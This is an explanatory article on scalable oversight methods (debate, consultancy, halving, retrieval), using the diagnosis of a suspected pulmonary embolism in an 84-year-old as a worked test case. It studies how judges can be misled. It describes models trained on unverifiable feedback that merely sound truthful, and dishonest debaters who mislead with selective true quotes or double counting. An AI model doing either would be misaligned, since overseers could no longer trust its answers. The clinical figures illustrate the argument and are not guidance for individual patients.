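# Overseeing AI when the evidence is too large for the judge to read: debate, decomposition and retrieval, with medical diagnosis as the test case

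## Judging an answer without reading all the evidence

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. The judge, who has to decide whether an AI system's answer is right, is a person or, in many experiments, a weaker AI model standing in for one. Judging an answer can be hard even when everything relevant fits on a page. It is much harder when the answer rests on evidence the judge will never read, such as a diagnosis that an AI system has drawn from a long patient record and a large share of the medical literature.

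*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described it as making effective use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Recent work leans toward the second definition. For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) starts from AI systems that are more intelligent than humans. But the older definition probably fits oversized evidence better, because a judge can be as skilled as the AI system and still be unable to read everything the system has read. The methods remain experimental, and according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there is no documented case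 of a frontier AI company using them in production.

### Why AI systems depend on human judgment

Developers train AI systems on human judgments largely because nobody can write down rules for what makes an answer good, but people can often tell which of two answers is better. In the standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. They also use AI models as graders in place of people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that human labels are expensive and machine labels can be brittle.

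Medical answers get this kind of human review too. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes a network of more than 260 physicians who assess whether example answers to health questions are accurate. dig.watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* reports that these physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 answers, about 2,700 each if split evenly.

All of this assumes that the reviewer can tell a right answer from a wrong one. When the reviewer can't, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, expect training to produce models that merely sound truthful. The model needs no intention to deceive, since its reward depends only on the reviewer's approval. Reviewers also penalise the mistakes they notice, so the mistakes that remain after training tend to be the ones they are worst at noticing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues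 (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, attribute this effect to optimisation pressure. They were writing about AI systems that carry out safety research, but the same should hold wherever people grade answers they cannot verify.

### Too much to read, too little expertise, too little time

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give several reasons why a person's direct answer to a question may be wrong. One is missing knowledge. Their example is a judge who must decide whether an injury was medical malpractice, where a correct answer may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. A layperson could spend a month reading the entire case file and still not know whether the surgeon's decision fell within accepted practice.

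A judge with enough expertise can still be limited by the amount of material or the time available. Suppose the case in the example goes to someone trained in both medicine and law, but the file runs to many thousands of pages and involves a disputed research literature. Even this ideal judge cannot decide on the basis of everything relevant, because there is too much to read. If the file is only thirty pages but the judge has ten minutes, the judge will still miss things, despite being able to understand every page and read them all in an afternoon.

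Having too little time and having too much to read overlap, since a judge with unlimited time could read anything. In practice, they differ in whether a realistic amount of extra time would fix the problem. A modest amount is enough for the reading questions in Michael and colleagues' experiments, which concern short stories of about 28,000 characters. They chose questions that most of five readers got wrong with 45 seconds of access to the story, and that every reader without a time limit got right. No realistic amount of extra time would be enough for a judge facing thousands of studies.

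A judge who lacks expertise needs different help from a judge who has too much to read. A plain-language explanation helps a judge who lacks expertise, but a judge who cannot read the whole file cannot check whether the explanation matches it. Pointing to the decisive page helps a judge who has too much to read, if that judge can understand the page.

Many experiments on oversight create a gap between the AI system and the judge by hiding a text or image from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object that this is artificial, because future AI systems will probably also exceed people in reasoning and factual knowledge. That criticism seems right for hidden-text experiments in general, but hiding a text is much more realistic when the experiment represents a judge who has too much to read. In medicine, there is also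 a gap in expertise whenever the judge is a patient or a doctor from another specialty.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems should argue in front of the judge, each with an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The simplest version of the game has five parts:

1. Both AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
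3. The two take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The reward is zero-sum. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning, and whatever one gains the other loses.

The judge needs to be told what counts as winning, and one suggested instruction is to pick the debater who said "the most useful true thing".

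"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge deciding where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge switches to Alaska. The second replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If the first debater has no answer to that, Bali wins. The judge changed sides twice, each time because of a fact that one of the debaters had a reason to bring up. The debate didn't cover the beaches or the airfare, but when both debaters are strong, one line of argument can stand for all the lines they might have taken.

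The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' explicit claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If so, a debater that lies will usually face an opponent able to show the judge why the statement is false, and repeated play will train both systems to be honest, because honesty wins. Otherwise, the same training will teach them to mislead. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test for each kind of question and judge. They acknowledge that training AI systems to be convincing sounds dangerous, but their defence is that the opponent is rewarded for exposing any trick.

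The debates are mainly for training. Once a system has learned to give answers that would hold up in a debate, its users can take the answer without going through the debate. People don't have to judge every training debate either, because a model trained on human verdicts can judge most of them. This saves human time but does not improve the quality of the verdicts.

In the original game, no debater has to defend a falsehood, but experimenters usually assign the sides so they can measure how often the true answer wins. They call the debater arguing for the true answer honest and the one arguing for a false answer dishonest. These labels refer only to the answer each side defends, and a dishonest debater can do much to persuade the judge with well-chosen true statements.

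### Consultancy, the comparison with a single adviser

To test whether the opponent in a debate adds anything, Michael and colleagues introduced a comparison condition without one, called consultancy. A single adviser, the consultant, argues for one of two possible answers, and the judge asks questions before deciding. The experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, without telling the judge which. In their version, the consultant may write twice as much per turn as a single debater, so the judge gets the same amount of argument per round as in debate.

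They designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which one system that knows more than the judge tries to win approval. Consultancy also resembles everyday use of AI. Someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer hears from one adviser and can only ask it further questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws this parallel explicitly. The resemblance is limited because a good AI system is right far more than half the time.

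Kenton and colleagues warn that this fixed rate of wrong answers makes consultancy fairly easy to beat in their own experiments. They therefore added a condition in which the judge answers without help, and another, open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. If debate beats consultancy, that shows an opponent is useful when the adviser is often wrong. It is usually harder for debate to beat a judge who works alone or has the full text, and those comparisons have to be tested separately.

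### When the question is too big to show

In the five-part game, the judge can see the whole question. Irving and colleagues list this among the simplifications that a realistic version would have to drop, since a question may come with more material than a person could look at or understand. For example, the judge might be asked whether a ten-billion-pixel image of the sky supports cosmic inflation, a theory about the early universe, or which article about cats is the best on the whole internet.

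One solution is to let the debaters see everything and reveal small parts of it as they argue, such as a region of an image or a passage from a web page. The judge decides based on these fragments and the debaters' statements about them. Answers can also be too long for the judge to read. If the task is to write a 100-page summary of how effective quantitative easing (large-scale bond buying by central banks) was, each debater commits to a full answer at the start, and the two then reveal the parts of either answer that they want to argue about. In medical diagnosis, the main difficulty is usually the amount of evidence, because the answer may be the name of one disease while the evidence includes the patient's record and any relevant research.

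Debate works only if what the debaters reveal is authentic or, in the words of the 2018 paper, "cannot be a lie". Suppose both debaters see how a coin landed but the judge does not, and one claims heads while the other claims tails. The dishonest debater can describe the coin in as much detail as the honest one, so the judge has no reason to believe either and must guess. Honesty then earns no more reward than lying. If either debater can uncover the coin, the judge can see who is right.

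Even a very small amount of authentic evidence can change the outcome of a debate. The same researchers built a prototype in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal only one pixel to the judge during the debate. If one player makes a false claim about a pixel's colour, the other can reveal that pixel and win. A player who declines to do so in effect concedes that the claim is true. Most claims therefore never need checking, because the threat of a check is enough to deter lying. In informal play the researchers found it extremely difficult to lie, though they ran no formal experiment.

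With text, the equivalent of a pixel is a verified quotation, a passage that software has confirmed is in the source. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge saw these passages highlighted in yellow and so knew that the words were verbatim. But a debater can pick a genuine sentence that gives a false impression of the whole, and the judge then depends on the opponent to find the sentence that corrects it. And confirming that a sentence appears in a medical study doesn't show that the study was sound.

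Debate is one of several ways to present a large body of evidence to a judge. Decomposition splits a question or the evidence into parts small enough for someone to judge separately, and combines the results. Retrieval searches a large collection and selects the passages that a judge or a model will see. Decomposition makes the judge rely on how the parts fit together, and retrieval on the choice of what to leave out, both of which are hard to check.

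### Why medicine is a demanding test

Irving and Askell listed what a good test of debate would need. The experimenters should know the true answer, the false answers should be plausible, the debaters should know more than the judge, and the judge should be able to check at least some facts. Diagnosis can meet all of these requirements. Several diseases may explain the same symptoms, a later test or the course of the illness often shows which disease it was, and a patient's record contains many individual findings that a judge can look up.

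Medical diagnosis is a demanding test case because all three of the judge's limits can apply at once. There is far too much evidence to read, much of it takes specialist training to interpret, and a clinical decision may be urgent. Many diagnoses also depend on weighing several weak indications, which suits debate less well than a dispute that can be settled by checking a single pixel.

AI systems already answer medical questions on a large scale. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 25 percent of whom had used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 39 percent of physicians said they used AI to summarise medical research and standards of care, up from 13 percent in 2024, and 17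 percent said they used it to assist with diagnosis. Physicians who rely on such summaries are already judging claims about studies they may not have read.

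## What evidence a medical diagnosis rests on

No physician could read all the research that might bear on a diagnosis. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical literature, held more than 40 million citations and abstracts in March 2025, according to LIMSWiki. Nearly all are irrelevant to any one patient, so the number of new clinical trials is a better measure of what a conscientious doctor would have to follow. Bastian, Glasziou and Chalmers (2010), in *Seventy-Five Trials and Eleven Systematic Reviews a Day*, counted 75 trial reports a day, up from about 14 when the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane criticized the medical profession for having no critical summaries of its trials. A doctor who spent ten minutes on each of the 75 would read for twelve and a half hours a day. For 2018, *Partially systematic thoughts on the history of systematic reviews* reports well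 over two million articles a year, including tens of thousands of controlled trials.

### Systematic reviews and pooled estimates

Doctors cope with this volume by relying on systematic reviews. To answer one specific question, a systematic review tries to gather all the evidence that meets criteria fixed in advance, using explicit methods meant to limit bias. This definition comes from the Cochrane Handbook, as quoted in *Poor Quality in Systematic Reviews on PTSD and EMDR*.

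But researchers now publish too many reviews for anyone to read. Bastian and colleagues counted 11 a day in 2010. *Evidence-based health policy in Germany* cites a count of nearly 80 a day for 2019, and *Epistemonikos*, which describes a database of reviews, estimates 104. Many of them overlap. *Managing overlap of primary study results across systematic reviews* reports that one search found 57 meta-analyses on a group of drugs that prevent stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. Reviews of the same question can also reach different conclusions, so a debater who quotes a systematic review has not necessarily settled the question.

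Few judges could check a review by redoing it. According to *The automation of relevant trial registration screening for systematic review updates*, the average review takes 463 days and 881 person-hours, which is about 22 weeks of full-time work for one person. Reviews also go out of date. Only around a third are updated within two years, and it typically takes a year and a half for a new trial to be included in any review.

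Many systematic reviews contain a meta-analysis, which combines the results of the studies into a pooled estimate. For a diagnostic test, the reviewers first reduce each study to four counts: patients with the disease who tested positive, patients with it who tested negative, and the same two counts for patients without it. From these they calculate sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease who test negative. They then average each proportion across the studies, usually giving more weight to larger studies.

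Schouten, Geersing and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy of conventional or age adjusted D-dimer cut-off values*, did this for a blood test that helps rule out blood clots. They used a random-effects model, which allows the test's true accuracy to differ between groups of patients. They also estimated sensitivity and specificity jointly, since a change that improves one often worsens the other. They found 2,696 publications, read 307 in full and kept five, which covered 13 groups of patients and 12,497 people. A judge could read those five papers in an afternoon, but would have to look through the other 2,691 to know that the reviewers had kept the right ones.

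### The length of a patient's record

The patient's own record can also be too long to read. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, measured the notes available to emergency physicians at the start of 730,968 visits to one American health system between 2006 and 2023. In 2006 the median patient had 5 notes and 1,735 words. By 2022 the median was 359 notes and 58,662 words, and nearly one patient in five had a record longer than *Moby Dick*. Patients aged 65 and over had a median of about 80,000 words across the whole period. The full records are longer, because these counts leave out laboratory results, radiology reports and notes from other hospitals.

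A record of median length, 58,662 words, takes almost four hours to read at 250 words a minute. Patterson and colleagues estimate that an emergency physician who sees three new patients an hour has about 20 minutes for each, including the interview, examination, tests and treatment. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians* (Rotenstein and Molina, 2024) discusses a study of 79 emergency physicians who spent a median of 6.82 minutes per patient in the electronic record. Even if they had spent all of that time reading, they would have covered only about 1,700 words, or 3 percent of the median record.

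An AI system can read far more of a patient's record than a doctor does. The median record in 2022 was about 98,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That already fitted within the 128,000-token limit of GPT-4 Turbo, the model Patterson and colleagues used as their example in 2024. A doctor who asks an AI system about such a patient is therefore like a judge who has seen a few pages of a source that the system has read in full.

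### A suspected clot in the lung at age 84

Suppose an 84-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, which can kill if untreated. A CT scan with injected contrast dye would show the clot, but it exposes her to radiation and the dye can damage the kidneys, a risk Schouten and colleagues put at 14 percent and possibly higher in older patients. So the doctor first orders a D-dimer test, which measures fragments that clots release into the blood as they break down. Her result is 700 micrograms per litre.

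Whether 700 counts as negative depends on the cut-off. The conventional cut-off is 500, but D-dimer levels rise with age, and most people over 80 exceed 500 whether or not they have a clot. A newer rule sets the cut-off at 10 times the patient's age, which is 840 for this woman. The American Heart Association's *Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (Creager et al., 2026) accepts the newer rule for patients whose probability of embolism before the test is below 50 percent. By that rule her test is negative and she doesn't need a scan.

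That conclusion depends on five claims:

1. The findings are right: her symptoms, pulse, medical history and blood result are as the record has them.
2. Clots are uncommon enough in patients like her, before the test.
3. The test is accurate enough.
4. The studies that measured its accuracy apply to her.
5. The probability that remains after the test is low enough for doctors to stop looking.

The measured rate of pulmonary embolism depends heavily on which patients researchers count. Creager and colleagues state that fewer than 10 percent of patients evaluated for pulmonary embolism turn out to have one. In general practice, *YEARS clinical decision rule for diagnosing pulmonary embolism* found 41 cases among 748 suspected patients, or 5.5 percent. Kelsh, Said and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Age-Adjusted D-dimer in Patients Aged ≥50 Years*, found embolism in 16.1 percent of 1,135 patients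 who had both a D-dimer test and a scan, and *Beyond the clot* found it in 25.2 percent of scanned patients over 70. The figures from scanned patients probably overstate the risk before a D-dimer test, because doctors tend to scan the people they are more worried about. Fatah, Catella and colleagues (2025), in *Raising the D-dimer bar*, cite an older figure of 44 percent for suspected patients over 80, but that group probably included many patients whose symptoms alone would have led to a scan.

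A better starting point can be calculated from Schouten and colleagues' results, which cover only patients without a high clinical probability. In their worked example of 1,000 such patients over 80, the age-adjusted cut-off correctly rules out a clot in 175 more people than the conventional one. Specificity rises by 20.5 percentage points, from 14.7 to 35.2 percent, so those 175 people are 20.5 percent of the patients without clots. That means about 850 of the 1,000 have no clot and about 15 percent have one.

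Whether the studies apply to this woman depends on her own details and on the patients and settings they covered. Most of them excluded patients who were already taking blood thinners, so a single line in her medication list could make their results irrelevant. *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings* pooled patient data from 23 studies on the expectation that the best approach would vary with how common embolism is, the mix of patients and the physicians' experience. Creager and colleagues also warn that the newer D-dimer rules might miss clots where embolism is common.

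The last claim concerns the probability of disease below which a further test would do more harm than good. *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients* (2004) put it at 1.8 percent for pulmonary embolism, and Kline, Courtney and colleagues (2008) rounded this to 2 percent in *Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria*. *Retrospective Single‐Centre Evaluation of Alternative D‐Dimer Thresholds* describes about 1.8 percent as generally acceptable. Creager and colleagues also accept a failure rate of 2 percent, meaning that 2 in every 100 patients cleared without a scan may have a clot.

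These widely used figures are uncertain. Lessler, Isserman and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Low-Risk Patients for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism*, arrived at 1.4 percent using somewhat different assumptions. They also reported that the five most influential inputs, including the cancer risk from a scan and the death rate from untreated embolism, have little research behind them. Their model covers patients who meet low-risk criteria, including being under 50. An 84-year-old is at less risk from a cancer that may take decades to develop but at more risk from kidney damage, so her threshold could be higher or lower.

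### Can one disputed number change the decision?

The probability of a clot after a negative test follows from three inputs: the probability before the test (p), the sensitivity and the specificity.

probability after a negative test = p × (1 − sensitivity) / [p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity]

The numerator is the share of patients who have a clot that the test misses. The denominator is the share of all patients who test negative.

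Suppose 1,000 patients are tested for a clot, the prior probability is 15 percent and the test's sensitivity is 97 percent. Of the 150 patients with clots, the test misses 4.5 on average. If specificity is 40 percent, 340 of the 850 patients without clots also test negative, and the probability of a clot after a negative test is 4.5 out of 344.5, or about 1.3 percent. If specificity is 15 percent, 127.5 of them test negative and the probability is about 3.4 percent. With a threshold of 2 percent, a patient who tests negative goes home if specificity is 40 percent but has a scan if it is 15 percent.

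Schouten and colleagues' two specificities for patients over 80, 35.2 and 14.7 percent, are close to the ones in this illustration. A debater could quote either of them word for word, and a judge who put 14.7 percent into the formula with a sensitivity of 97 percent would order the scan. That would be a mistake, because 14.7 percent is the specificity at the cut-off of 500, while the sensitivity of 97 percent belongs to the age-adjusted cut-off, which has a specificity of 35.2 percent. The lower cut-off of 500 clears fewer healthy people but also misses fewer clots. In the worked example, it misses 4 fewer among roughly 150, so its sensitivity is 2 to 3 points higher than the 97 percent or more that the reviewers found for the age-adjusted cut-off. A patient over 80 with a result below 500 therefore has a probability of a clot well under 1 percent. For a patient below the age-adjusted cut-off,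 the matching pair of 97 and 35.2 percent gives about 1.5 percent.

This woman's result of 700 lies between the two cut-offs. In the worked example, 179 of the 1,000 patients fall in that range, and 4 of them (about 2.2 percent) have clots. So the same review supports a probability below the 2 percent threshold if the judge compares her with everyone who tests negative, and slightly above it if the judge compares her only with people whose results resemble hers. The second comparison uses more of what is known about her, but it is based on very few missed clots. The reviewers' margin of error runs from 2 to 6 clots, or about 1 to 3 percent.

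Follow-up of real patients is more reassuring. Creager and colleagues cite a study of 3,346 patients in which doctors did not scan people whose results fell between the two cut-offs, and only 0.3 percent of those people had a clot diagnosed within three months (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 1.7). Most patients in the study were much younger than 84. Follow-up also tends to find only the clots that cause symptoms, while scans pick up small ones that may never need treatment.

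The table below starts from the age-adjusted cut-off (prior 15 percent, sensitivity 97 percent, specificity 35.2 percent) and changes one input at a time. One alternative sensitivity comes from *Deep vein thrombosis and pulmonary embolism*, a study of a single brand of D-dimer test.

| Input changed | New value | Source of the value | Probability of a clot after a negative test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
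| None | – | Schouten and colleagues | 1.5% |
| Specificity, low end of the confidence interval | 29.4% | Schouten and colleagues | 1.8% |
| Specificity, high end of the confidence interval | 41.5% | Schouten and colleagues | 1.3% |
| Sensitivity, most accurate type of test | 99.6% | Fatah and colleagues | 0.2% |
| Sensitivity, one brand | 95.2% | Fatah and colleagues | 2.3% |
| Sensitivity, another brand | 93.7% | *Deep vein thrombosis and pulmonary embolism* | 3.1% |
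| Prior, general practice | 5.5% | *YEARS clinical decision rule* | 0.5% |
| Prior, scanned patients over 70 | 25.2% | *Beyond the clot* | 2.8% |

A change in the sensitivity or the prior alone can therefore move the case across the 2 percent threshold. The probability exceeds 2 percent if the sensitivity is below about 96 percent or if the prior is above about 19 percent. The specificity probably doesn't affect the decision, because no value within its confidence interval raises the probability above 2 percent. With Lessler and colleagues' threshold of 1.4 percent, a scan would be warranted even with the starting values.

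The two low sensitivities are somewhat doubtful. The 95.2 percent comes from a study that excluded patients over 80. The 93.7 percent reflects 5 missed clots out of 79, and its confidence interval of 85.8 to 97.9 percent includes the starting value of 97 percent. But the brand of test matters a good deal. Fatah and colleagues describe an 86-year-old with an embolism whose D-dimer result ranged from 590 to 1,170 across five different tests. With an age-adjusted cut-off of 860, whether that patient had a scan could have depended on the brand.

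Experts disagree even about what counts as a missed clot. Stals (2023), in *The diagnostic management of suspected pulmonary embolism in special patient populations*, presents an analysis of 20,553 patients. For those aged 80 and over, estimated failure rates reach 3 to 4 percent under rules that raise the D-dimer cut-off when the clinical probability is low. Stals and colleagues nevertheless see no safety concern. They argue that some of the clots formed after the visit, that committees often blamed embolism for deaths with no clear cause, and that even a normal CT scan is followed by a clot within three months in 1.2 percent of patients. These arguments also apply to the age-adjusted rule, which is a different one. If Stals and colleagues are right, a judge who treats 2 percent as a firm limit will order scans that do little good.

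### What a judge must see to settle a claim

The claims in this case differ greatly in how much of the evidence a judge would have to see.

A judge can check a claim of the form "a study shows X" by reading one passage. For example, *Accuracy of D-Dimers to Rule Out Venous Thromboembolism Events across Age Categories* (Der Sahakian, Claessens and colleagues, 2010) reported that specificity fell with age among 1,004 emergency patients, and the abstract is enough to confirm that it reported this. Many claims about the patient can be checked the same way, such as her D-dimer result, which is one line in the record.

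No passage can prove that "no study shows X", but a single counterexample refutes it. In 2013, Schouten and colleagues wrote that only retrospective analyses had confirmed the age-adjusted strategy. A debater could still quote that sentence accurately today, but the opponent could answer it with one 2014 study that tested the strategy prospectively. A single counterexample would also refute the claim that a patient takes no blood thinners, but it may be one line among 80,000 words. Debate suits such claims because the opponent has a reason to look for the counterexample. If the opponent produces none, the judge learns only that the opponent's search failed, so debate's reliability on these claims depends heavily on how good automated search is.

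"Most studies show X" is a claim about a count. Ten supporting quotations don't establish it, because there may be twenty studies on the other side. The judge needs a complete list of the relevant studies and the result of each. Two debaters can narrow a disagreement about a count to a single study by repeatedly halving the list, but they first have to agree on what belongs in it, which is not obvious in the D-dimer case. The five papers in Schouten and colleagues' review report on 13 groups of patients but come from only three research teams, so the total depends on whether one counts papers, patient groups or teams. The reviewers also set aside another 107 publications that had tested D-dimer without the age-adjusted cut-off.

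A pooled effect is calculated from all the studies and usually appears in none of them. A judge can look up the number in a review, but that confirms only what the reviewers reported. To check the number itself, the judge needs the counts from every study, the reasons for including or excluding each one, and the statistical model. A small error in one study may barely change the result, while a questionable rule for choosing studies can change it a lot even if every entry is correct. Some of the inputs may not be public. Schouten and colleagues asked the original research teams for tables broken down by age and cut-off, and all of them agreed. So a judge with all five papers might still be unable to reproduce the sensitivity that the decision about the 84-year-old partly depends on.

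Clinical impressions are the hardest to settle, because no text records what they are based on. The Wells score, a common way to estimate the probability of embolism before testing, gives 1.5 points for a heart rate above 100, 1.5 for recent surgery, and 3 if the doctor thinks embolism is more likely than any other diagnosis. Suppose the woman has a fast pulse and had an operation three weeks ago. She scores 3, and under the two-level version of the score a negative D-dimer test is enough to rule out embolism. If the doctor also thinks embolism is the most likely diagnosis, she scores 6 and goes for a scan whatever the D-dimer result. In the studies that Stals analysed, doctors gave that opinion for between 21 and 62 percent of patients, depending on the study. Some of the difference must come from the patients, since clots were about three times as common in one of the studies with the highest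 percentages as in the study with the lowest.

These impressions are still informative. Kline and colleagues asked doctors in 13 emergency departments to estimate the probability of embolism without a formula, before they knew any test results. Among 8,138 patients, clots turned up in 3.0 percent of those given a probability below 15 percent, 10.4 percent of those given 15 to 40 percent, and 31.1 percent of those given more than 40 percent. A judge who ignores the doctor's impression because no document supports it would discard good evidence. But an AI debater can quote only what the doctor wrote down. If the note reads "embolism most likely", the judge can confirm the words but cannot tell whether another doctor at the bedside would have agreed.

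## How debate reduces a long argument to one short check

A debate can be short because it follows only one of the many arguments the two sides could have. Irving and colleagues picture these arguments as a tree. Each answer branches into possible objections, each objection into possible replies, and so on. With ten reasonable things to say at each of six turns, the tree contains a million debates, but the judge reads only one, which is six statements long.

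### Why one line of argument can stand for the rest

An answer is right only if it survives every objection, so its full justification is the whole tree. A single path is evidence about the rest of the tree because of how the debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, chose it. Suppose both are strong and Alice wins. Bob would have used a better objection at any of his turns if he had one, so her win suggests that the objections he left out would also have failed. If Bob is weak, her win shows much less, because he may have missed an objection that would have beaten her.

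Similarly, whether an opening move in the board game Go is good depends on an enormous number of possible continuations, but one game between two strong players is decent evidence about it. A novice who could not have found any of the moves can still count the score at the end.

Irving and colleagues need some unusual rules to keep a debate on one path. A debater who abandons a line of argument loses. In their vacation example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob counters with Bali. Alice can't then switch to Hawaii, because switching concedes that Bali beat Alaska. A debater also wins by exposing a single flaw, even if that means leaving the opponent's other points unanswered. In competitive debating between people, a team that leaves points unanswered is penalised. Irving and colleagues worry that judges will find their rule unintuitive and still believe an emotionally convincing point after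 the opponent has shown that another point was misleading.

### What debate can decide in theory

To work out the limits of debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for a fast program in complexity theory. The running time of such a program grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The researchers gave the debaters unlimited computing power and asked which yes-or-no questions the judge could then settle.

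Without debaters, the judge can answer only the questions it can work out alone. If one debater makes one statement, the judge can also confirm answers that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it may be very hard to arrange a hospital rota without clashes, but anyone can check a finished rota. If Bob may reply, the judge can settle whether Alice has a statement that no reply defeats. Each further turn adds another layer, and the full game has this form:

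∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, H is the judge, the x's are Alice's statements and the y's are Bob's. The formula means that Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next statement, and so on, with the judge accepting at the end.

The 2018 theorem is that this game can decide any problem in PSPACE if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes problems that would take exponentially many steps to work through, such as whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a turn limit. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem has the form above. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*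 credits that result to Chandra and Stockmeyer in 1976. The new contribution in 2018 was the proposal to train AI systems this way.

Irving and colleagues offer the theorem only as an analogy. They don't expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE, but they take the result as a sign that a weak judge need not limit what strong AI systems can safely be trained to do. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that computing power is the right thing to model. They argue that even a superhuman AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest such problems, and that its advantage over people probably lies in facts it has learned. That seems closer to medicine, where the AI's main advantage is that it has read more than the judge.

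### Counting trials by halving

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate the technique most useful for a medical literature. Alice states how many primes lie below some huge number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until a single number remains. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

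The same method works on a list of clinical trials. Suppose the debaters and the judge agree on a numbered list of 64 trials of a drug, and Alice claims that 41 of them favour it. The true number is 31, slightly less than half. In each round, Alice splits the disputed group in two and gives a count for each part. The two counts must add up to her count for the whole group.

| Round | Alice's counts | True counts | Part that Bob disputes |
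| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Trials 1–32: 16; trials 33–64: 25 | 16 and 15 | Trials 33–64 |
| 2 | Trials 33–48: 12; trials 49–64: 13 | 7 and 8 | Trials 33–48 |
| 3 | Trials 33–40: 7; trials 41–48: 5 | 4 and 3 | Trials 41–48 |
| 4 | Trials 41–44: 2; trials 45–48: 3 | 2 and 1 | Trials 45–48 |
| 5 | Trials 45–46: 1; trials 47–48: 2 | 0 and 1 | Trials 47–48 |
| 6 | Trial 47: 1; trial 48: 1 | 1 and 0 | Trial 48 |

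The judge reads trial 48, finds that it does not favour the drug, and rejects Alice's claim. No matter how she had divided the ten extra trials, Bob could have kept disputing a part that contained at least one of them until a single trial was left. Six rounds would also have been enough if she had overstated the total by only one. If her total of 41 had been correct, Alice could have given true counts throughout, and the last trial would have supported her whichever parts Bob disputed.

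Each doubling of the list adds one round, so 1,024 trials take ten rounds and about a million take twenty. But the verdict shows only that 41 is wrong. To establish that 31 is right, Bob would have to defend his own count in the same way.

Halving works here because the total is the sum of the counts in the two halves. Irving and colleagues say that it works perfectly when lines of evidence combine by a simple operation such as addition, and that they don't know whether it works in general. Many pooled estimates come close to this form. In the simplest meta-analysis, the pooled effect is a weighted average, which is one sum divided by another, and debaters could split each sum into halves. In a random-effects model, the weights also depend on how much the trials differ, so Alice would first have to commit to a figure for that variation. In the standard method, the debaters could check that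 figure with further sums.

The method can't detect a trial that is missing from the list. If Alice left ten unfavourable trials off the list, every count she gives could still be true. Bob would need a separate debate about the list, in which he produces the missing trials. The boundaries between groups also have to be exact. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe a dishonest debater who claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Two rounds later, the debater claims that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". That is true only if the range includes 5, which is then counted twice because it also belongs to the lower group. A trial reported in two papers could be counted twice in the same way.

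The judge also has to be able to score trial 48 by reading only that trial, using a rule such as "fewer patients died in the treated group". The judge can't do this if the result is credible only because other trials found the same thing, or if nobody has said whether "favours the drug" refers to survival or to a blood test.

Finally, Bob has to know which of Alice's counts are false, so he must have scored nearly all the trials correctly himself. If Alice has falsified a single entry and Bob guesses at every round, he has a 1 in 64 chance of reaching it. The judge would do as well by picking one trial at random. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives a similar result for someone reviewing a conference schedule, where checking one of J requirements at random guarantees only a 1/J chance of exposing a conflict.

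An AI debater can easily read 64 trial reports. For harder problems, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that Bob may need far more computing power to find the flaw in Alice's argument than she needed to produce the argument. In some arguments, an honest debater with realistic computing power cannot find the flaw.

### Cross-examination

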